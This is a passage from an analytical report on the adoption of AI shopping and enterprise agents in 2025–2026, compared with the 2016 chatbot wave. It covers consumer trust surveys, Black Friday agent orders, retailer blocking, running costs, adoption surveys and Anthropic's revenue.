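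The bank's figure had risen from 49% in 2025, when the bank asked the question in the same way. Those who did not plan to use AI were more likely to give personal or ethical reasons (42%) or say it took away the personal side of giving (37%) than to distrust its recommendations (26%). The people who distrusted its recommendations make up about 19% of everyone surveyed (0.72 × 0.26). Gifts are unusual in raising such personal objections, since few people would feel guilty about letting software reorder detergent.

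Visa sells payment services for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the jump from 23% to 61% when the question names Visa. People may want a company that will refund them if the agent makes a mistake, or they may respond more warmly to a familiar name. PYMNTS Intelligence found some demand for protection. The most common condition for trusting an agent was human support if something went wrong (40%), followed by approval before any purchase (37%). But 31% of Americans said no condition would be enough, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates. Differences that large are hard to explain by the quality of the agents, since people in all three countries can use many of the same ones.

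People currently have good reason to be careful. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the 330 trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion.

Approving a purchase also takes little effort. Suppose that effort is worth $0.50, and catching a wrong purchase saves $20 of trouble. Skipping approval makes sense only if the agent is wrong less than 2.5% of the time (0.50 / 20). If a mistake costs only $2, as it might with a repeat order of toothpaste, the threshold rises to 25%. People who find agents useful may therefore go on approving purchases for years, except for small and routine ones. The 6% who would accept full autonomy is weak evidence of how many purchases agents could make with approval, so forecasters should specify whether they are counting purchases made with approval or without it.

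### Handing over production systems

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to let agents change production systems, the live software that their customers and employees depend on. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a July 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In that survey, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents allowed some unreviewed changes or were working towards it. In VentureBeat's August survey the figure was 56%, which looks like a sudden loss of trust.

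The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 at companies with autonomous agents. If July's sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so a 19-point fall would be unlikely by chance in random samples. But the respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That difference alone does not explain the fall, because the share among decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%. The two groups may still have differed in other ways.

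An earlier survey weakens the case for a trend. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* puts the share at 66% of 157 respondents in June, compared with 75% in July and 56% in August. Companies are unlikely to have loosened their rules in one month and tightened them sharply in the next. If the June figure used the same base, the share fell 10 points from June to August, which is within the margin of error.

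The wording is also a problem, because the headline figure combines current practice with plans for the next year. In August, 32% of respondents at companies with agents already allowed some low-risk changes without review, and another 24% were building towards it. The headline figure could therefore fall because companies dropped their plans, even if none took authority away from an agent. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, but this mostly reflects the same shift. The most relevant figure for forecasting use is 32%, or 27% if companies without agents are included.

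Companies can adopt agents and still keep a human reviewer. In a survey reported in Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people overseeing them, though this is an expectation and may not match what they eventually do.

### Whether trust follows performance

Optimists reply that people will distrust agents less and delegate more once they have seen them work. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, argues in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch* (2026) that consumers need reliable purchases under their own supervision before they will accept fully autonomous ones. He has a product to sell, but the general idea has independent support. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies,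 which found that a robot's performance explained more of people's trust than human or environmental factors did.

Experienced users also seem more willing to delegate. Prior experience with AI reduced the disclosure penalty in the sales calls studied by Luo and colleagues. Frequent AI users were more likely than consumers in general to trust Visa with payments made by agents (71% versus 61%). Neither result proves that experience creates trust, because people who already trust AI are likely to use it more. A better test would follow the same people over time, for example by recording how often they manually approve an agent's actions in their first week and again a year later.

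The rapid growth of general assistants in customer service is stronger evidence because it shows what people did. Still, the flat use of company chatbots does not fit a simple link between trust and performance, and neither does companies' growing trust in automated tests of their agents. According to the surveys in VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of companies that fully trusted these tests nearly tripled between June and July, although agents that had passed them failed customers as often as before.

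Trust probably depends more on people's past experience than on what the software can now do. If so, it should grow fastest where people use an agent often, notice its mistakes quickly and can undo them, as with a general assistant that drafts an order for approval. It should grow slowly for a company chatbot that customers try once a year. Michael Brown, a Visa economist, told USA TODAY that consumers were once very hesitant to bank online. That is a fair precedent, but he chose a case in which people overcame their hesitation, and customers have already had about a decade to overcome it with company chatbots.

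## Testing integration, distribution and cost

A shopping bot that interprets every request correctly can still fail if it has no access to the store's inventory data, if customers don't know it exists, or if it costs more to run than it earns. Better language models don't solve these problems by themselves. If these problems explain much of the 2016 chatbots' failure, they could slow the adoption of AI agents too.

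### What a shop's bot had to connect to

When a customer asked a 2016 bot for a blue shirt in medium, the bot needed several systems that the business had often bought from different suppliers:

- **Stock.** The bot queried the inventory system for availability and price. A restaurant's bot queried a booking system instead, and had to hold the table while the customer decided.
- **Identity.** The bot had to match the person writing to a customer in the shop's records, to find an address or a past order.
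- **Payment.** It took card details or sent the customer to a payment page, then waited for approval.
- **Orders.** It recorded the sale and reduced the stock by one, or the website might sell the same shirt again.

Microsoft's Bot Framework spared developers from rebuilding a bot for each chat app, but these connections differed from one business to the next.

Identifying users was especially awkward because Messenger gave a bot one ID for each person, while an app using Facebook's login received a different ID for the same person. A retailer therefore couldn't tell when someone messaging its bot also used its app. A year after the launch, Facebook released a tool for matching the two IDs (Larionov 2017, *Messenger Platform 2.0 Debuts at F8*). The same release let a bot and a customer service program pass control of a conversation to each other. This feature might have prevented the double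 replies at 1-800-Flowers, but Facebook offered it only to selected businesses at first.

According to MarTech's *Inside chatbots' year of growing pains*, Messenger let people buy products through bots, whereas Kik had only tested purchases, partly because some of its users were too young to have credit cards. Matt Tepper of the advertising agency Wunderman told MarTech that the industry had neglected customer records. He wanted bots to use what a company already knew about a person, as Nike's Jordan brand did by asking people to link its bot to their Nike+ accounts.

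### How people found bots

In November 2016, seven months after the Messenger launch, about 78% of American adults had not heard of chatbots, according to an online Harris Poll for the agency DigitasLBi, reported by MarTech. If only people who had heard of chatbots used them, at most 22% of adults could have used one, however good the bots were. But someone could message a florist's bot without knowing the word "chatbot", so use could have been higher. The poll is therefore better evidence that few people were looking for bots than that few had come across one.

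Developers had to choose between a large audience and a visible place in the app. Kik displayed more than 200 of its 20,000 bots in its bot shop and promoted some of them heavily. It also let users bring a bot into a chat with friends by typing its name, and a Kik manager said that bots with this feature spread much faster. Messenger had about a billion users but no section for browsing bots until it added Discover in April 2017.

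Jill Sherman of DigitasLBi told MarTech that use was also low because most Messenger bots did only one thing and gave people no reason to return often enough to form a habit. A directory like Discover doesn't solve that problem. Facebook removed Discover in 2020, which suggests that few people used it, although the company was also simplifying the app at the time.

General assistants have largely solved the problem of finding the right bot for users, who can open the same assistant for a recipe, a router fault or a pair of shoes. A shop now has to get the assistant to recommend its products instead of persuading customers to seek out its own bot.

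### Facebook's rules

A business with a Messenger bot relied on Facebook to reach its audience and had to follow Facebook's rules. In March 2018 Facebook stopped approving new bots and apps on Messenger while it reviewed how outside developers used people's data. It was responding to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. Existing bots kept running, and approvals resumed about five weeks later.

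The pause cannot have caused the retreat from bots, which had already begun, and the number of bots on Messenger kept growing afterwards. At most, developers learned from the pause how suddenly they could lose access.

The rules on sending messages probably mattered more to the business case. The Black Tux, which rents out tuxedos, told MarTech that it hoped to run adverts that opened a chat with its bot, then market to people who had not yet rented anything. In 2020 Facebook stopped businesses from sending free promotional messages more than 24 hours after a customer's last message. Businesses could still pay to send sponsored messages after that, so later promotions, which had looked free, became an advertising expense.

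The risk that a platform will change its rules reduces investment even if the rules never change. Suppose a bot takes two years to earn back its cost, and each year there is a 25% chance that a rule change makes it useless. The chance that it lasts long enough to break even is 56% (0.75²). A business faces less of this risk if it can move its bot to another platform or runs it on its own website.

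### Why commerce grew inside WeChat

WeChat is the strongest evidence that a chat app could support commerce without software that conversed well. The Chinese company Tencent launched it in 2011, and by the end of 2016 it had almost 900 million monthly users, about as many as Messenger had when it opened to bots. Its language technology was similar to that of the Western bots. Businesses on WeChat typically gave customers a menu of buttons and a few automatic replies to keywords.

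WeChat also had its own payment system, which Tencent added in 2013. It spread quickly when people began using it to send cash gifts at the Lunar New Year. In January 2017 Tencent introduced mini-programs, small apps that open inside WeChat without installation. A mini-program can use the customer's WeChat identity and payment account, so the shop only has to connect its stock and orders. Tencent put the value of mini-program transactions in 2019 at about 800 billion yuan, or roughly $115 billion.

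WeChat's mini-programs are mostly screens and buttons. WeChat is therefore evidence for the 2016 claim that businesses could reach customers inside a messaging app, but not for the claim that people wanted to shop by conversation.

China also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the design of the app:

- Few people had credit cards, so a phone payment often replaced cash. In the United States it had to replace a card that already worked.
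- Google's app store was unavailable, and Android users relied on many competing stores. Avoiding an installation was worth more to them.
- Shops and restaurants displayed QR codes that opened their WeChat pages, which gave customers a way to find them offline.
- WeChat had no messaging rival of similar size, so a business could reach most of its customers through one app.

The two countries differ in at least four ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. Messenger provides a partial check, because by the spring of 2017 it also had menus, a directory and purchases through bots, yet commerce did not take off. This suggests the features were not enough without the surrounding conditions, although Messenger's versions were newer and more limited than WeChat's. Comparing the countries does show that poor language technology cannot be the whole explanation for the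 2016 collapse.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

The closest recent parallel to the Messenger launch is Instant Checkout, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 to let Americans buy products without leaving ChatGPT. The shopper asked for a product, tapped "buy", and confirmed the address and payment. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant, which charged the customer and shipped the goods. OpenAI began with Etsy sellers and promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow.

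OpenAI withdrew the service in March 2026. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a report by The Information that only a dozen Shopify merchants were live. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30, which is still only 0.003% of a million.

OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire ..." (Retail Gazette, *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms*). Analysts and press accounts gave several more specific reasons.

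| Reason | How it obstructed sales | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | ChatGPT could show items that were out of stock or never meant for sale there | Live data from merchants |
| Tax and compliance | Rates and duties vary by product and place | Tax and payment software |
| Fraud | A merchant sees less of the buyer's behaviour than on its own site | Shared checks on agents and buyers |
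| Merchants' control | Loyalty schemes and baskets with several items were hard to support | The merchant's own checkout |
| Shopper habit | People were used to researching with AI and paying elsewhere | Time, or a clear advantage |

A more intelligent model would not directly fix any of these.

The evidence of problems on the merchants' side is stronger than the evidence about shoppers. In a March 2026 Forrester survey of regular users of such assistants in the United States, Britain and Canada, completing a purchase was the least common use. But British and Canadian users had no access to Instant Checkout, and Americans could buy from only a few merchants, so low use was likely whether or not people wanted to buy this way. Still, American shoppers could buy from Etsy and Walmart, and Retail Gazette described uptake as weak.

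OpenAI kept the product search and gave the checkout back to merchants. Retailers including Target, Sephora and Nordstrom now supply ChatGPT with product data. Merchants can also build apps inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers link their accounts, use the retailer's loyalty scheme and pay through Walmart. Shopify's merchants can complete sales in a browser window within ChatGPT.

This resembles Facebook's retreat from open conversation to menus in 2017, since both companies dropped the ambitious feature and kept their users. But OpenAI soon tried again. Wahba reported that in November 2026 it introduced a Wallet that works with American Express, Visa and Mastercard, so that agents can pay within limits the customer sets. A forecaster who had treated the March withdrawal as the end of buying through ChatGPT would have been wrong within eight months.

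### Agents' share of Black Friday orders

Agents placed less than 1% of orders over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Before the weekend, the software company Salesforce expected AI to "drive" $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global sales for the week, or 21%. Salesforce's figure also includes purchases that AI only influenced, so the two figures are compatible.

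More precise estimates are less reliable. 虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, reports that agents made 0.4% of transactions and accounted for 0.2% of transaction value. It cites Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, as its source. But Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts the average agent order at $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. If agents placed 0.4% of orders at those prices, their share of the value would be about 0.9%, more than four times the published figure. At least one of the numbers must cover a different set of orders.

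Data from the payment company Stripe allow a rough check. Purchases through agents on its systems reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion, or about $2.7 million a day, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). That daily figure is about 0.02% of the $13.1 billion that Adobe estimates Americans spent online on Black Friday. The true share is probably higher, because many agent purchases do not go through Stripe, though some of those that do come from outside the United States. Agents' share was likely well below 1%, perhaps 0.1% or less.

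Forter's network had 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season. These orders rose 16-fold between early September and late November, doubling about every three weeks.

Part of the increase came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September. In the last week of November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter detected. Orders from other agents still rose about 7.5-fold (16 × 0.47), partly because of the shopping season.

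FinWave Japan reports that 41% of the people who bought through an agent over the weekend were using one for the first time. Orders could fall sharply if these buyers do not return, so February's volume will be more informative than Black Friday's.

What agents buy also matters for forecasts. Flights, accommodation and other travel made up more than 40% of agent spending on Stripe in the first half of November, but retail made up 63% on Black Friday. An agent saves more effort on a trip with several bookings than on a packet of batteries, so travel spending may be a better guide to ordinary demand than spending during a weekend of discounts.

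### Retailers that block or admit agents

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its shop in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* adds that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon is also in court against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser with an agent. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading an appeals court.

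Amazon has a commercial motive too. Its own shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year, according to a Kearney report that Wahba cites. In *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) presents the dispute as being about who owns the customer relationship and how the companies will share the money.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes other retailers that have chosen differently. QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns fashion brands, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. When someone chooses a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket.

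An invented example shows why their choices differ. A retailer earns $10 from an order on its own site, including advertising, but only $7 from one placed by an agent. If it blocks agents, a share x of those shoppers will buy elsewhere and the rest will come to its site. Blocking pays when:

10 × (1 − x) > 7, or x < 30%

A shop with very loyal customers should therefore block agents, while a little-known shop that would lose nearly all these sales should admit them. In PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), 45% of consumers who shop with AI had bought from a retailer new to them. More than half of those who used AI for research they had once done on Amazon still bought there. Amazon thus has good reason to expect customers to return without their agents.

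Amazon's block on outside agents matters for forecasts because Amazon is so large. If it handles about 40% of American online retail, a common estimate, and admits none of them, agents placing 10% of orders at every other shop would account for only 6% overall. A settlement between Amazon and one large AI company could raise that share quickly without any improvement in the software.

### What is easier than in 2016

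Agents can now search, fill the basket, enter an address and pay on a shop's ordinary web pages, so the shop does not have to build anything. On Forter's network, the share of agent orders that went through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November.

The other orders went through protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging product details, baskets and payments between a shop's systems and an agent. OpenAI and Stripe developed one, and Google has another. A rough calculation from these shares and the 16-fold growth in orders suggests that orders through protocols almost quadrupled, while orders through ordinary pages grew about 85-fold. The growth therefore came mainly from ordinary pages, which need no cooperation from merchants, whereas Instant Checkout had to sign merchants up. The shift also reflects which products became popular, since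 Muse and Grok, two of the three agents with the most orders, both use ordinary pages.

An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages, as a shopper would, looks like the automated programs that shops try to keep out. Forter warns retailers that blocking all automated traffic turns away paying customers. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare offer ways for an agent to prove its identity with each request. This helps shops that want to admit agents, but it also makes agents easier for Amazon to recognise and refuse.

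Protocols reduce the number of connections companies have to build. If 1,000 shops each connect separately to five assistants, they need 5,000 connections. If all of them use one protocol, each shop and each assistant connects once, for a total of 1,005. Even with two rival protocols that every shop supports, the total is only about 2,000.

Writing the connections has become cheaper too, because programming is among the tasks that agents do best. A developer can ask one to draft the code that links a booking system to an assistant. But an agent can't write code that overcomes a business's refusal to grant access, and it can't correct a shop's inaccurate stock figures. For many purchases, the main obstacle is now getting permission and accurate data rather than building the connection.

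### Running costs

A scripted bot cost almost nothing per message, but its owner had to pay people to maintain it. An agent needs less scripting but costs money every time it runs. This difference affects which companies can afford an agent.

A company breaks even when it completes F / (s − c) contacts a month, where F is the fixed monthly cost, s is the saving from each completed contact and c is the cost of running the software for that contact. The figures below are invented.

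| | Fixed cost per month | Saving per contact | Running cost per contact | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | $8,000 | $5 | $0 | 1,600 contacts |
| AI agent | $2,000 | $5 | $1 | 500 contacts |

The agent makes sense for smaller companies, but above 6,000 completed contacts a month the scripted bot is cheaper if it can do the same work. A large company may therefore keep scripts for simple requests and use an agent for the rest, which would make its customers' use of agents look low.

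The cost of a task grows faster than the number of steps in it. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and the model processes the whole conversation again at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of n steps requires the model to process 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. That is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps and about five million for 100 steps, or 92 times as many. Providers usually discount text that the model has already processed. With a 90% discount, the 100-step task costs about 41 times as much as the 10-step task, or about $3 if the shorter task costs 7 cents.

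Running costs can make an agent impractical even if it works well. Anthropic's strongest public model cost an average of $26.54 per task in one company's tests. At that rate, the model would cost 12% of the average $218 order placed through an agent, which is more than many retailers earn on a sale. Shopping agents therefore need cheaper models or much shorter tasks.

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, about a fifth of respondents said that costs constrain their use of AI. That share may understate the problem, because a company that is only running a pilot has a small bill and may not notice the constraint until it expands its use. Falling prices per token do not necessarily reduce a company's bill, because it can spend the savings on longer tasks or better models.

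## Measuring where agents stand now

Published figures for business adoption of AI in 2026 range from 18% to 89%. Most of the spread comes from what the surveyors counted and whom they asked. Before using a figure as a starting level, a forecaster should find out the exact question, who answered it, how many answered, and what the publisher sells.

### Companies that have agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, the best single source on the availability of agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June 2026. It defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and are capable of "autonomously planning and executing ...", which would exclude scripted messaging bots.

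| Most advanced use of agents | Large organisations, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Large organisations are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and "scaling" means going beyond a pilot in at least one business function. The 2026 sample included 595 people from large organisations. If the 2025 sample included about as many, the margin of error on the 13-point rise is about 5 points, so the rise is probably real. However, the respondents volunteered for an online survey and are not a random sample.

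Most of the rise apparently came from organisations that were already trying agents, because the share with no agents fell by only 3 points. If every remaining trial became a full deployment and no other organisations started, the share with full deployments would reach 73%.

Scaling agents in one function is also a low bar. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents report scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The shares for all 11 functions add up to 84%. About 29% of respondents work for organisations that scale agents somewhere, so those organisations do it in about three functions on average (0.84 / 0.29).

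### Why KPMG's figure is higher

KPMG, which sells advice on AI as McKinsey does, publishes a higher number. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that 62% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026. That includes agents that nobody uses yet. The nearest equivalents in McKinsey's survey are the 57% of large organisations that were at least piloting agents and the 73% that were at least experimenting with them. KPMG's 62% falls between these figures, so the two surveys agree fairly well about how many large companies have started working on agents.

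KPMG's survey is a much less reliable guide to the trend in agent deployment than to its level. According to KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), the share deploying agents was 11% in the first quarter of 2025, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth. With 130 respondents each quarter, the margin of error on the last change would be about 11 points, so the 16-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. KPMG suggests that leaders had adopted stricter ideas of what counts as a true agent. That is more plausible than a mass withdrawal within three months, but it means the series does not measure the same thing each quarter. Other answers moved just as implausibly, such as the share of organisations that had changed their entry-level hiring because of agents, which rose from 18% to 64% in one quarter.

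KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports deployment at 55% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second, when KPMG surveyed 204 leaders. If the third-quarter sample was the same size, the 9-point rise to 62% that quarter has a margin of error of almost 10 points. The rise may be noise, so forecasters should not extrapolate from it.

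### Official statistics

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. The Bureau asks about AI of any kind, so these figures are a rough ceiling on the share of firms with agents.

The figures are low mainly because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that the share rose to 32% when each firm counted in proportion to its employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, provides the numbers needed to work out what this implies for big companies. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of jobs. If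 L is the share of those firms that use AI, and S is the share of smaller ones:

0.991 × S + 0.009 × L = 18%

0.439 × S + 0.562 × L = 32%

Solving gives about 18% for S and 43% for L. This treats all firms within a group as alike, but the biggest ones adopt most, so the share of firms with 250 or more employees that have adopted is probably somewhat below 43%.

Even so, 43% for AI of any kind is far below the 89% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents who report regular use of AI in at least one function. Allen examined a similar gap. In a November 2025 survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, while the Census Bureau put adoption at 18% of firms. Allen thought the main cause was most likely the difference in samples and weighting. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure only to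 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points.

Much of the rest must come from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and Allen suspects that firms still read its broader new question as asking about substantial use. About a tenth of the Bureau's respondents do not know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, which could also affect McKinsey's survey, where 44% of the respondents who described their own use of AI were C-level executives.

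Surveys of workers measure use better. In a November 2025 survey that Allen cites, 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for work, but only 12% used it every day. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year. These figures include anyone who asks a chatbot to reword an email, and no official survey yet counts how many workers hand tasks to agents.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are the strongest case against the comparison with messaging bots. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 31% of large organisations and about 20% of all organisations were scaling them. Of all respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the function itself with coding agents. Even a single cancelled subscription counts towards that figure, but cancelling one is still a purchasing decision. There is no comparable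 evidence that messaging bots replaced other software in company budgets.

Organisations that gain the most from AI are also more likely to report that costs have limited their use of coding agents. McKinsey identified 92 respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and called its value significant. Among their organisations, 18% had limited their use because of costs, compared with 6% of others.

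Coding agents avoid several of the problems that hurt the 2016 chatbots. A developer chooses the tool, uses it every day and can test its output, whereas a customer with a lost parcel gets whatever chatbot the shop has installed. The success of coding agents is therefore good evidence about adoption in other work that experts can check quickly, such as data analysis, but weak evidence about adoption in customer service.

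The survey also shows that the meaning of "agent" is unsettled. About 20% of respondents were scaling coding agents, but only 10% were scaling agents in software engineering. Some of the gap may come from organisations that use coding agents in IT instead, but many respondents evidently did not count coding agents as agents when asked about software engineering. Forecasts should specify the kind of agent they cover.

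### Revenue as a sign of demand

The best evidence of spending is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which sells a widely used coding agent. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. A company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing, so the figures deserve more trust than survey answers.

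Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Nothing in the bot wave was on this scale. Slack's developer fund totaled $80 million, and Anthropic now takes in more than that in half a day.

Existing customers account for most of the growth. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, reports from the filing that net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure usually divides what last year's customers spend now, counting those who left as zero, by what they spent then. On that definition, last year's customers would have gone from spending $1.38 billion to about $12.4 billion, or 73% of the $17 billion in third-quarter revenue.

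Net revenue retention of 900% is very different from what happened with the 2016 chatbots, which people tried and dropped, but it does not show how many customers stayed. It would also be 900% if half had left and the rest spent 18 times as much as before. More than 11,900 customers each bring in over $100,000 a year, so the revenue comes from more than a handful of buyers, though a few could still account for much of it.

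Revenue is a poor measure of agent adoption in several other ways:

- **It covers more than agents.** Anthropic also earns money from people who only chat with Claude and from companies that use its models for single-step jobs such as sorting documents.
- **It is a cost to the buyer.** A company can spend heavily on agents for a year before it finds out whether they pay.
- **Companies count it differently.** 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites Goldman Sachs analysts who say that Anthropic books everything customers spend through its cloud partners as revenue and then treats the partners' share as a cost. If a customer spends $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100, while a company that reports net revenue, as OpenAI does, would report $80.
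- **Customers can change supplier.** Blake (2026), in *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend*, reports that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by over a third, from a projected bill of more than $1 billion a year, and moved employees to its own GitHub Copilot. Anthropic lost revenue, but Microsoft's programmers presumably went on using coding agents.

Revenue growth has slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 51%. Growth may have slowed further within the third quarter. 赵 cites an estimate of 3.4% to 6.6% a month for August and September, compared with about 33% a month in the first seven months of the year. The estimate depends on an annualised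 revenue figure for the end of July, so it is much less certain than the quarterly totals.

Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall. 赵 cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, in which AI use was still growing fast while spending was flat at best. To estimate how much work agents do, a forecaster should look at the number of tasks or tokens as well as dollars.

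### Returns

Measured gains have not kept up with spending. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. That share was about the same as in 2025, although the share scaling AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% reported the larger effect that McKinsey uses to identify high performers. The pattern was similar in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,110 executives in 20 countries, where 39% were scaling AI or driving its adoption throughout the organisation, but only about 11% stood out for how they had built it into their operations.

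The most relevant figure for the work that messaging bots once did is from Gartner, which found that 24% of customer service leaders could show positive returns in early 2026. Like McKinsey's 37%, this figure covers all AI, not only agents. Blake quotes a separate KPMG finding, also 24%, for the share of organisations achieving returns at scale in several uses.

Low shares like these don't mean that everyone else lost money, since many companies can't tell whether they did. Only 26% of the leaders in KPMG's second-quarter survey had a full, real-time view of what their AI systems cost to run, and a company can't calculate its return without knowing the cost. Real gains can also be too small to notice in a company's accounts. If agents save a fifth of employees 5% of their time, they free 1% of all working hours, and profits rise only if the company puts those hours to use or pays for fewer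 of them. This may be why 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive while far fewer saw an effect on earnings.

KPMG found in late 2025 that 59% of leaders expected a measurable return within 12 months. Blake gives the same percentage and time frame for the third quarter of 2026. Unless Blake repeated the old number by mistake, the expected return has stayed a year away.

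### Agents withdrawn after launch

The evidence is weakest on retention. Nobody appears to have followed a fixed sample of AI agents after launch, as Janssen and colleagues did with 103 chatbots. Anthropic's 900% figure describes customers' spending, which can rise even if a customer replaces every agent it runs. Blake cites Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, but a forecast can't show how many agents have lasted so far, and many of the cancelled projects will never have launched.

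Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, has published a survey figure of 74% for companies that rolled back an AI agent. Sinch benefits if buyers worry that agents fail without better infrastructure. The term is also vague, since a company that restores last week's version of an agent after a faulty update has rolled it back but still has an agent. Finally, counting companies makes withdrawals look more common than counting agents does. Suppose every company runs ten agents, and each has an independent 12.6% chance of a rollback. The share of companies with at least one is:

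1 − (1 − 0.126)¹⁰ = 74%

In that case 87% of the agents were never rolled back. A forecaster should not use the 74% as a withdrawal rate.

McKinsey could produce a better estimate from data it already has. It surveyed 552 people in both 2025 and 2026, so it could count how many of their organisations were scaling agents in the first year but had only a pilot, or no agents, in the second.

### How well companies predict their own use of AI

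Many forecasts rely on what managers say they will do, and Tinkoff and colleagues checked one such prediction. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample does not explain the gap. Respondents also overestimated growth, with 13% expecting AI to increase the workforce and 8% later reporting an increase.

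This year 39% expect cuts. If the same proportion of those expectations comes true, about 17% will report cuts in 2027 (0.39 × 14 / 32). But one year is thin evidence for that ratio, and McKinsey ran the second survey only 10 or 11 months after the first, so some of the expected cuts may have come later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an even lower official figure, with AI-related falls in employment at only 2% of firms, most of which are small.

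Companies have recently been much better at predicting whether they would use AI at all. TechInformed describes a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared firms' expectations with the share using AI six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did. Firms had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. These are totals, so firms that dropped their plans may have been offset by others that started using AI unexpectedly.

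The difference makes sense because a manager can decide to start using AI, but cutting jobs also requires the AI to do enough of the work. Plans to introduce agents within six months therefore deserve more weight in a forecast than predictions of what the agents will achieve.

### Starting levels for a forecast

Where nobody has measured agents directly, the table gives the nearest substitute.

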